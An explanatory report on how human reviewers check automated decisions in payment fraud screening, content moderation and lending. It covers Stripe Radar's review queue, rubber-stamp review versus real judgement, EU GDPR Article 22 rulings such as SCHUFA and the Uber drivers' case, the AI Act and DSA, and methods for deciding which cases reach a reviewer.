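# Human review of automated decisions in content moderation, fraud screening and credit: how it works in practice

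## What a human review step is and where it sits

In human review of automated decisions, a person examines a case that a machine has already scored, flagged or decided. Social media platforms use it for posts that may break their rules, shops and payment firms for card payments that may be fraudulent, banks for loan applications, and public agencies for benefit claims. The machine may be a model trained on past cases or a list of fixed rules. The review may happen before or after the decision takes effect, and may cover every case, a selection of cases, or only those in which somebody complained.

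The *human review step* is the point at which a person examines a case handled by an automated system. Organisations add this step because machines make mistakes, because a law requires it, or because people dislike having a computer decide about them. Some reviewers weigh each case and reverse the machine when it is wrong, while others confirm whatever is on the screen, and an outsider may struggle to tell which is happening. A flagged card payment shows where the step sits in the process.

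### One payment, from score to appeal

Stripe processes card payments for online businesses and screens them for fraud with a system called Radar. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a model weighs hundreds of risk factors and gives each payment a score from 0 to 99. Radar's default thresholds, the scores at which the treatment changes, are 65 for "elevated" risk and 75 for "high" risk. A payment that scores 23 goes through, while Stripe blocks one that scores 92 without sending it to the card network. A payment that scores 68 falls in the middle band, where Radar makes no clear recommendation. If the shop's plan includes a review queue, the payment waits there for a person to check it.

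The reviewer works for the shop. Stripe's *Review payments* lists what the reviewer sees: the risk level, the amount and time, some of the factors behind the score, and other payments to the same shop from the same customer, card number or IP address. The reviewer can approve the payment, refund it, or refund it and report fraud, which also adds the card and email address to the shop's block list.

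Stripe typically processes a payment before it enters the fraud review queue, so doing nothing has the same result as approving it. A shop can avoid this by authorising the card first and collecting the money later. Bank of America's *Fraud Management FAQ* describes holding an order until the merchant accepts or rejects it. Neglecting that queue delays good orders, instead of letting bad ones through as a neglected Stripe queue does. Adyen, another payment firm, also gives merchants a manual review queue and automatically sends them the reviewer's verdict.

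The remedy for a wrong outcome depends on who it harms. An honest customer whose payment scored 92 and was blocked has to persuade the shop. The shop can add the customer to an allow list, which stops Radar from blocking later attempts with that card or email address, but the customer still has to buy again. Someone whose stolen card went through at 68 can dispute the charge. If the payment is still in the review queue when they do, Stripe closes the review automatically.

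### Two kinds of error and what they cost

A false positive is a flag on a legitimate case, such as the honest customer who scored 92. A false negative is a bad case that the machine let pass. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in their law review article *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a system that catches more true cases will typically raise more false alarms too. If a shop lowered its block threshold from 75 to 65, it would stop more fraud but also turn away more honest buyers. This trade-off is a commercial choice, and Stripe's *Radar risk settings* presents it as one, with settings called "Maximize protection", "Balance risk and revenue" and "Maximize revenue".

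Even a confident flag can be wrong quite often. Stripe recommends refunding some payments hours after they are made, and it publishes the expected chance that each one will lead to a fraud warning or a fraudulent dispute. That chance is 72% at "very high" confidence and 60% at "high". If a shop followed every "high" recommendation, about 40 of every 100 payments it refunded would have led to neither.

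Moving a score threshold reduces either wrong approvals or wrong rejections but increases the other. A reviewer can reduce both if they know something the score leaves out. Stripe advises shops to review only payments where human judgement adds something. It also recommends giving reviewers order details and map links so they can see, for example, whether a delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder.

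The harm from each type of error varies a great deal by sector. In payment fraud screening, it is mostly financial. A false positive loses the shop a sale and annoys a customer, who can often pay another way. A false negative usually costs the shop the disputed sum. But if the customer passed 3D Secure, an extra identity check at the checkout, the loss typically moves to the bank that issued the card, according to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*. Because the shop bears most of the losses from both errors, it can at least compare them in its own accounts.

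The harm from a wrong content moderation decision is hard to measure in money, and the platform bears only part of it. Wrongly removing a post silences its author, and restoring it a week later does not bring back the audience it would have had when it was first posted. Leaving a threat up harms someone who never agreed to take that risk.

If a predicted default is treated as the flag in credit decisions, a false negative is a loan that goes bad, which shows up in the lender's books. A false positive is an applicant who would have repaid, and nobody finds out because the lender never made the loan. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of people in consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) report that for credit institutions a good decision is at least profitable, keeps defaults low and complies with the law. They add that other standards, such as non-discrimination, may matter too.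 A default rate counts only the loans a lender made, so a lender could have a low default rate while wrongly refusing many applicants.

### Four places for a person

A reviewer who decides payments in the middle band, such as the one that scored 68, can correct errors in both directions, but only inside that band. The honest customer whose payment scored 92 never reaches this reviewer. Neither does a thief whose payment scored 23, though Stripe warns that payments of normal risk can still turn out to be fraudulent. The reviewer therefore sees the uncertain cases but none of the errors the system made with high confidence, and a narrower band leaves more errors unreviewed.

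Some organisations have a person confirm every adverse decision, such as a block, removal or refusal, before it takes effect. A shop could come close to this by reviewing high-risk payments before it collects the money, and Stripe advises merchants to consider review before they write a rule that blocks every matching payment. Confirming every adverse decision lets a reviewer see all the false positives before they do harm, including those affecting people who would never have complained. The reviewer still doesn't see false negatives, because the machine passes them without a flag. The work is also awkward, because every case arrives with the same recommendation and, if the machine works well, nearly all of those recommendations are right.

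Appeals add the affected person's own account, which earlier reviewers often lack. A cardholder can explain a hotel address or a purchase at four in the morning. But appeals come after the decision has taken effect, and only from people who complain. Some people don't know there is anything to complain about. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes that people are not always aware that an automated system is deciding about them. Others give up or buy from a different shop. Appeals also reveal missed fraud only if the victim notices it. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that a system makes few mistakes.

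Checking samples afterwards is the best of these arrangements for estimating a system's overall error rate, as long as the sample includes cases that nobody flagged. It is a poor remedy, however, and the EDPS objects that the harm may already have happened by the time a reviewer looks. The EDPS adds that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed, which is especially worrying if the system does worse for some groups than for others. It recommends samples that cover different groups, closer checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and a process for using the findings to change the system and the training of its operators.

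It is also hard to tell whether blocking a payment was right, because a payment that never took place cannot be disputed. Stripe alters the reported score of a small subset of payments to measure its false positive rate and other metrics, presumably so that it can let through some payments it would have blocked and see how they turn out. Lenders have the same problem with refused loans, and it costs them more to find out whether a refusal was right.

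### Judging a case and ratifying it

Suppose Stripe recommends two refunds with "high" confidence and two reviewers accept one each. Anna compares the payment with earlier orders from the same card, calls the customer, hears an implausible story, and issues the refund. Ben selects everything on the list and clicks refund. The log has the same entry for both, even though only Anna investigated.

Anna exercised independent judgement, because she assessed the evidence and would have approved the payment if the evidence had supported it. Ben's click was *ratification*, which means confirming the machine's recommendation without an assessment that could have led to another result. Their reviews differ in what would have happened if the machine had been wrong, which can't be determined from the agreement rate alone (the share of reviewed cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation).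 If a system is right in 97 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 97 times and a reviewer who never looks agrees 100 times, so their decisions differ only in the three cases the system got wrong.

The EDPS is similarly cautious about high agreement. It cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises the question of whether the officers judge for themselves. That seems right, and nobody can tell which it is without knowing how often the officers caught the system's errors (their catch rate). Disagreement doesn't prove much either, because a reviewer could reverse every twentieth case to look busy without judging any of them.

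Diligent reviewers may also ratify a decision because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Experts have this bias too. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly for both experienced and inexperienced readers.

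### Wagner's quasi-automation

An organisation can also design the reviewer's job so that it consists of approving the machine's decisions. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this *quasi-automation*: people serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system". He is mainly concerned with responsibility. Special rules for fully automated decisions may no longer apply once a person is nominally involved (this report covers the legal tests later), and that person may then take the blame for the machine's decision.

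One of Wagner's three cases is Facebook's moderation of posts; the others are self-driving cars and police searches of air passengers. Facebook's moderators typically had a few seconds per item and could review only the items an automated system selected. The system chose items by the number and kind of complaints, the urgency Facebook assigned to them, media coverage, and whether the complaint came from a privileged source such as a judge. Wagner relies on anecdotal reports for his claim that dozens of users had to complain before anyone at Facebook acted, and he is describing the late 2010s, so the case works better as an illustration than as a measurement.

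From these cases, and from guidance by European data protection authorities, Wagner draws seven criteria. A system comes closer to quasi-automation:

- the less time the reviewer has for the task;
- the less qualified the reviewer is for it;
- the more legal liability falls on the reviewer if something fails;
- the less support the reviewer gets for work that is often disturbing and needs high concentration;
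- the more the reviewer must adapt to the system, when the system should serve the reviewer;
- the less of the relevant information the reviewer can see;
- the less authority the reviewer has to change the decision, and the more rarely he or she uses it.

Wagner gives no cut-off for any of these criteria and does not test them against data on how well reviewers perform. Most of them describe working conditions, which an auditor can check without knowing which decisions were correct. The second half of the last criterion is more doubtful. Wagner holds that a reviewer who only very rarely disagrees with the machine very likely lacks sufficient agency. That is a fair suspicion if the machine is poor, but a careful reviewer would also rarely disagree with a machine that is right 97 times in 100.

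### What the organisation wants the person for

Crootof and colleagues approach the subject from the side of purpose. Lawmakers who require a person in an automated process rarely state what the person is for, they argue, and without that nobody can judge whether the requirement works. They distinguish nine roles, several of which one person may fill at once:

- *corrective*: fixing factual errors, adjusting a general rule to particular circumstances, or countering bias;
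- *resilience*: taking over, or stopping the system, when it fails;
- *justificatory*: giving reasons for a decision;
- *dignitary*: sparing people the experience of being handled purely as data;
- *accountability*: answering for the outcome;
- *stand-in*: serving as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation;
- *friction*: slowing the process down;
- *warm body*: keeping a human job in existence;
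- *interface*: helping users to deal with the system.

Züger and colleagues propose a further role from their work on lending, the handling of special cases, and a broader reading of resilience.

Crootof and colleagues consider the accountability role legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for events they could not affect. Elish's related term, "moral crumple zone", compares the nearest operator to the front of a car, which collapses to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

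The role also determines how much power the person needs. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. A reviewer who is there to explain decisions must understand how the machine reached them but doesn't need authority to change them. A liability sponge, who is there to take the blame, need only be present. An employee who can tell a customer why a payment failed but cannot unblock it may be doing useful interface work, but shouldn't be counted as a check on the machine's errors. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in such processes are stand-ins, but they give no count.

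## The standard the reviewer has to meet in law

Whether an employee who only clicks "confirm" satisfies the law depends on the country and the kind of decision. The European Union's broadest rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to banks, shops, platforms and public agencies since 2018. It restricts decisions made without a competent reviewer but doesn't describe one, so courts and regulators have had to work out what a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

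### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A recital, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), read the article as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if the person affected never invokes the right.

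The prohibition does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The recital mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as something a law might authorise. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide for the same three safeguards.

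A person can therefore matter at two points. If someone takes a real part before the decision is made, Article 22 does not apply. A person who steps in only afterwards is a safeguard for a decision that the article covers. Organisations have an obvious reason to claim that a person was involved before the decision, because this frees them from both the prohibition and its safeguards. If any click counted as involvement, one employee like Ben, who refunds everything on the list, would take thousands of decisions out of the article.

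European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they last revised in February 2018. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the guidelines require the intervention to be more than symbolic and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines don't bind courts, but most later definitions resemble them.

### How a score becomes the decision

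SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether a consumer will pay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

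Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are all met, and the CJEU took them in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring plainly did, and nobody disputed it.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the CJEU concluded that the score itself affects the applicant significantly.

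It followed that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates the score, even though another company sends the refusal. The CJEU argued that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would have a duty to explain the score but would generally lack the information, while SCHUFA would have the information but no duty to explain it.

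The CJEU didn't examine what the bank's staff did with the score or whether the refusals were correct. If a low score almost always leads to refusal, the score can be a decision under Article 22 even if a loan officer read every file and judged each case rather than simply following the score.

The CJEU had little evidence of how strongly lenders follow the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it relied on the referring court's description. Nobody measured lenders' reliance on the score for the case, and the judgment sets no percentage threshold for "strongly". The CJEU also left the referring court, in Wiesbaden, to decide whether German law authorises the scoring, which the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted.

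The reasoning may reach well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems, which also often prepare decisions. A fraud score that a shop follows without checking would seem to meet the first two conditions. One blocked purchase probably fails the third, but losing a bank account or a livelihood could meet it.

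### Uber and Ola: what the staff were said to do

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in Uber's decision to permanently deactivate four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that its software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision, Uber said, under internal protocols that required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. The two had to be unanimous, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which summarises the case at first instance.

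As described, this review step is stronger than most, but the court found that Uber had deactivated three of the drivers by automated means alone. Uber's protocols described what staff were supposed to do with any flag, but the court wanted to know what they had done in these three cases. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side.

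The fourth driver lost because the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber said it had held a personal interview with the driver before the deactivation, and the driver didn't dispute this. It probably helped Uber that an interview is easy to prove. But an interview shows only that somebody listened, not that the interviewer had the power to keep the account open.

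The interview also led the court to refuse that driver's request for an explanation, while it granted the other three. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the court limited this right to decisions without real human involvement, as Metikoš explains. He finds the limit unconvincing because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

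The case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was mainly about information. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, apparently a first in the Netherlands, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). Because that decision was fully automated, the court had no reviewer's work to assess. On appeal the drivers sought details of their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", among other things, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* describes such scores and profiles as inputs to automated decisions about work and pay. Uber and Ola both argued that the information was a trade secret. The appeal court ruled that this didn't justify withholding everything, and required them to disclose the factors and their relative weights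 in aggregate form.

Uber did not comply in time, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### Refusals without a reviewer in Austria and Hamburg

The German blog datenschutz notizen describes two regulators' decisions from September 2025 about processes in which nobody claimed to have a reviewer. In the Austrian case, a consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the contract, then rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement.

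Applying the SCHUFA judgment, the authority held that KSV1870 had itself taken an automated decision. No exception applied, because the agency had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent. The authority prohibited it from calculating scores on this consumer for automated decisions unless the consumer agrees. It accepted that the energy supplier's automated check was necessary for entering into a contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for telling the consumer too little. A company can therefore lawfully refuse a consumer within one minute and without human review, even if the agency that supplied the score acted unlawfully.

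The Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 after it rejected credit card applications without human intervention and sent boilerplate to customers who asked why. The company broke the law by failing to give those customers intelligible information about the logic behind the decisions. The fine is therefore weak support for the idea that a person must be involved in every refusal, although companies may well take that lesson from it.

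### Whether Article 22 is changing

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also loosen the contract exception. At present, an organisation may struggle to show that automation was "necessary" if a person could have made the decision just as well. Under the proposal, that fact alone would no longer defeat the organisation's claim.

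Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how the proposal would have affected the Uber case in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which the news site Netzpolitik reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. They argue that Uber could have called automated fraud detection necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though staff could have made the decisions. They are critics of the proposal, but their hypothetical follows fairly directly from its wording.

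The member states' governments in the Council partly reversed the proposed change. By March 2026 a first draft appeared to have dropped the new structure, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the second draft kept the prohibition. But that draft also kept the looser reading of "necessary" by moving it into a recital. Under this reading, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation isn't the only way to take it. The Austrian authority's lenient treatment of the energy supplier suggests that some regulators may already be close to this view.

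The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as its *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The summaries of that position in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) list no change to Article 22. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November. As of December 2026, the original wording of Article 22 still applies.

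### Duties for platforms and lenders

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, regulates complaints in more detail than first decisions. Article 17 requires hosting services, which include social media platforms, to give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. In that statement, the service must disclose, where applicable, whether it used automated means to detect the content or take the decision. The Act therefore allows a platform to remove a post without human review, provided it discloses the automation.

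Article 20 requires all but small platforms to run an internal complaint system, open for at least six months after a decision. People can complain about removals and about refusals to act on a report. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The act defines neither phrase. "Supervision" might mean reading each complaint or only overseeing a system that handles them, though the second reading would be hard to reconcile with the rule against relying solely on automated means.

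For consumer loans, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. Under Article 18, a consumer may request human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. This is a much lower threshold than "solely", and a lender can't avoid it by having an officer sign the refusal. Human intervention consists of a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance for the consumer to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer about the automated processing and how to contest the result. The directive doesn't create a right to a loan or specify what the reviewer must know or be able to see.

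The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closest to defining the reviewer's role. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must build such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

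These duties leave out much fraud screening. The entry on credit excludes systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", so the high-risk rules cover a bank's loan model but generally not its fraud model. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and it has no such exclusion. No entry covers ordinary content moderation.

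None of the AI Act's high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, adopted in summer 2026, delayed those for uses such as credit scoring by 16 months, to December 2027. Until then, lenders' obligations on human review come mainly from Article 22 of the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

### Three definitions of meaningful involvement

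Since February 2026, UK law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, under changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The statute doesn't define "meaningful" further, though ministers may specify by regulation which arrangements qualify. The classification matters less than in the EU, because UK law now allows most solely automated decisions, with a right to human intervention afterwards, and keeps the stricter rules for sensitive data. Under older, more concrete guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

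The Netherlands applies the GDPR and so starts from the European guidelines. In 2025 its data protection authority published more practical guidance on how organisations arrange the reviewer's work. According to this guidance, time pressure, lack of knowledge or a confusing screen can make an intervention meaningless even if the reviewer is formally free to disagree. The Dutch guidance resembles Wagner's criteria for quasi-automation and is the only one of the three approaches that explicitly addresses time.

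California's definition is the easiest to turn into a checklist. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including lending. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output and use it to decide, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules will affect banks less than the wording suggests, because California's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

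The British wording leaves the most room for argument. A reviewer who knows the system but sees only its score would fail the Californian test, because there is no other information to analyse, but could arguably meet the British standard.

### Five elements, and what records can prove

Together, these rules and rulings require the reviewer to have authority, competence, information and time, and require evidence that the reviewer used them. No single text contains all five requirements, and time has the weakest legal basis. An organisation that met all five would probably satisfy each of the definitions above, though no court has adopted the list as a test.

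| Element | Records that help to prove it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Job descriptions, system permissions, overrides that took effect | Whether managers discourage disagreement |
| Competence | Training records, results on cases with known answers | Whether the reviewer applies the skill under pressure |
| Information | Saved copies of the review screen, logs of files opened | Whether the reviewer read or understood them |
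| Time | Time stamps, caseload per shift | Whether an open case had anyone's attention |
| Actual use | Notes on the individual case, contact with the person, reasons for the result | Whether contrary evidence would have changed the result |

Authority is the easiest to document. If the software doesn't let the reviewer reverse a refusal, or if every reversal needs approval from a manager who never gives it, the records are enough to show that the organisation has not met the standard. There is usually reasonable evidence of the reviewer's competence and the information available to them too. Time stamps can show that a reviewer did not read a file properly, since four seconds is too short for a forty-page loan file, but they are weaker evidence of a proper reading, since ten minutes may include a break.

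Uber failed to show that its reviewers had actually exercised judgement in the cases of three drivers, and a better protocol wouldn't have changed that. It would have helped if the reviewer had written a note at the time naming the evidence they looked at beyond the flag and the driver's answer to it. Such a note is still limited proof, because a reviewer who has already decided to confirm the machine's decision can write a plausible reason, and software can now draft one. When reviewer and machine agree, the file can at best make it plausible that the reviewer exercised judgement, which was enough for the Amsterdam court.

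## Which cases reach a person and how much time each gets

Before reviewers open a case, their organisation has already largely determined how well they can work. It has set the thresholds that determine how many cases they receive and the number of staff hours available to review them.

### Six minutes or one

Suppose a system raises 10,000 flags a day and each takes six minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours a day. If each reviewer has six productive hours a day, the organisation needs about 167 reviewers. With 28, it has 168 hours, enough to spend one minute on every case, or to spend six minutes on about one case in six and let the system's decisions stand for the rest.

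Whether the 28 reviewers should spend six minutes on one case in six or one minute on every case depends on how much accuracy they lose by hurrying and how well they choose cases. Suppose a six-minute review catches 60% of the machine's errors in the cases reviewed. If the reviewers pick one case in six at random, they catch 10% of all the errors, so one-minute reviews of every case are better if they catch more than that. If the reviewers can find the sixth of the cases that contains half the errors, they catch 30%, which is much harder to match with one-minute reviews. A one-minute review may also fall short of the Dutch guidance on time pressure.

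The organisation can also change the threshold for sending cases to a person. If it halves the number of flagged cases from 10,000 to 5,000, reviewers can spend two minutes on each instead of one, but the system decides another 5,000 cases without review. No large platform can avoid this trade-off. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

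### Rules for choosing and ordering cases

Platforms usually set two score thresholds in advance and send the posts that fall between them to a person, as Lykouris and Weng describe. Automated decisions are most likely to be wrong on these borderline posts, so a reviewer has the best chance of changing the result.

Cases then wait in a review queue, where another rule decides which ones are reviewed first. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, list three rules that platforms use. One puts the posts most likely to violate policy first. The other two multiply that likelihood by recent or predicted views, to put the posts with the greatest expected harm first. A bank could use the payment amount instead of views.

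Four invented posts show how far the rules diverge:

| Post | Chance that it breaks the rules | Further views expected | Expected views of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 200 | 190 |
| B | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| C | 20% | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| D | 1% | 300 | 3 |

If the queue is sorted by highest score, the reviewer sees A first and will nearly always confirm the flag. If it selects scores in a middle band, the reviewer sees B. If it is sorted by highest loss, the reviewer sees C first. That makes sense given C's audience, but four out of five posts like C are harmless, so the reviewer will spend most of the day clearing them. Only a random sample is likely to include D.

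Reviewing the highest-loss posts first has a weakness, because nobody knows in advance which posts will spread. In an example from Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, one text post and one video arrive each period, and the reviewer can handle only one of them. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, for a total of 10. A video does 3 units in its first period and then, with equal odds, either nothing more or 6 units in each of the next four. Its expected harm is 15, so under both loss-based rules the reviewer takes every new video first. The text posts pile up, and half the reviewed videos would have done no harm after the first period anyway. It is better to review the text post and wait one period to see whether the video spreads.

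The researchers' own rule caps predicted views, so that a small chance of enormous reach counts for less. In simulations, it needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than existing rules to prevent the same number of views of violating posts. The viewing histories came from real YouTube videos, but the researchers made up the probabilities that a video broke content rules, so the saving isn't a reliable basis for a platform's budget.

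A model that learns from reviewers' decisions gets feedback only on the cases it sends them, so if it wrongly passes a certain kind of post, no reviewer will correct the mistake. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged posts fixes this, but it takes a lot of reviewers' time. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives 1 in 1,000 as a typical rate of missed violations among all content. At that rate, reviewers who check 10,000 random posts will find about ten violations, though they could easily find five or eighteen by chance. To estimate the rate to within 20% of its true value, they would have to check about 96,000 posts. At six minutes each, that would occupy all 167 reviewers for nearly ten days.

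### Learning to defer

A middle band sends people the cases the machine finds hard, and some of those are just as hard for people. *Learning to defer* instead trains a model to predict when a person will do better. It chooses the machine's decisions and the rule for handing cases over together, so as to minimise the expected cost of everyone's mistakes plus the cost of the reviews:

$$\min_{h,\,r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(h(x),y)\;+\;r(x)\,(\ell(m,y)+c)\big]$$

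Here *x* is the information the system has about a case, *y* is the right answer, *h(x)* is the machine's decision and *m* is the person's. The rule *r(x)* is 1 if the case goes to a person and 0 otherwise. The function *ℓ* gives the loss from a decision, which is zero if the decision is right, and *c* is the cost of a review.

Suppose a mistake costs €100 and a review costs €4. If the machine would be wrong about some kind of payment 20% of the time and a person 5%, sending it to a person costs €9 on average (€5 in mistakes and €4 for the review), while leaving it to the machine costs €20, so a person should decide. If the person would be wrong 18% of the time, sending it to them costs €22, so the machine should decide. A rule that sends every payment in a middle band of scores to a person would treat both cases the same way.

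The basic version of learning to defer ignores how many people are available. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one fraud analyst is better than all the others, the method sends that analyst everything, when they should get only the cases their colleagues would probably get wrong. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) estimate how likely each analyst is to err on each case, then assign cases within each analyst's workload limit.

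With fixed thresholds, a surge of borderline posts causes long waits, and during a lull reviewers sit idle while the machine makes mistakes they had time to catch. Lykouris and Weng's rule accounts for the queue by sending a post to a person only if the expected harm of leaving it to the machine exceeds the harm of delaying other posts, so *c* in effect rises as the queue grows.

All this depends on knowing when people err, and there is little data on that. Alves and colleagues tested their method on teams of nine synthetic analysts. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset built for this research, also uses synthetic experts, because large sets of real human decisions are unavailable or expensive. Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always judges correctly.

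The method fails if reviewers see the machine's output and repeat it, because *m* then equals *h(x)* and each handover costs *c* without improving the decision.

### Choosing in advance where to trust the model

People can also choose which cases a model handles. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Lai, Carton and colleagues asked participants to pick keywords marking the comments on which they trusted a model to detect toxicity. The system would then act on a comment only if it contained one of those keywords and the model classed it as toxic. Other comments could go to a person, though in the experiment nothing happened to them.

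The researchers recruited 240 crowd workers to stand in for moderators. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind the model was trained on, and half with Reddit comments, on which it did much worse. Participants searched for words, looked at how the model handled the matching comments, and submitted at least ten rules. A control group wrote plain keyword rules without a model, as many Reddit moderators do.

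On both Wikipedia and Reddit, a larger share of the comments caught by the participants' rules was actually toxic than when the model worked alone. On Wikipedia, the rules also beat plain keywords. Even a rule based on the word "you" was useful there, because the model could usually distinguish insults from ordinary address. On Reddit, the rules did no better than plain keywords, and slightly worse when participants also saw a list of the words the model relied on most. Participants could therefore improve a good model, but their rules couldn't make up for a poor one. When the researchers tried a version of the model on a real Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to switch it off because it raised too many false alarms.

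The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its model was small by current standards, and the study didn't focus on how many toxic comments the rules missed. The later routing methods described above use an algorithm to select which cases are handled without human review, which saves labour but gives moderators less say in the selection.

### Missing what is rare

Routing also determines how often a reviewer sees a real violation. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) reports that 13% to 20% of the videos a model had flagged on one large platform broke its policies, compared with a very low share of ordinary traffic. This rate matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment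 by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

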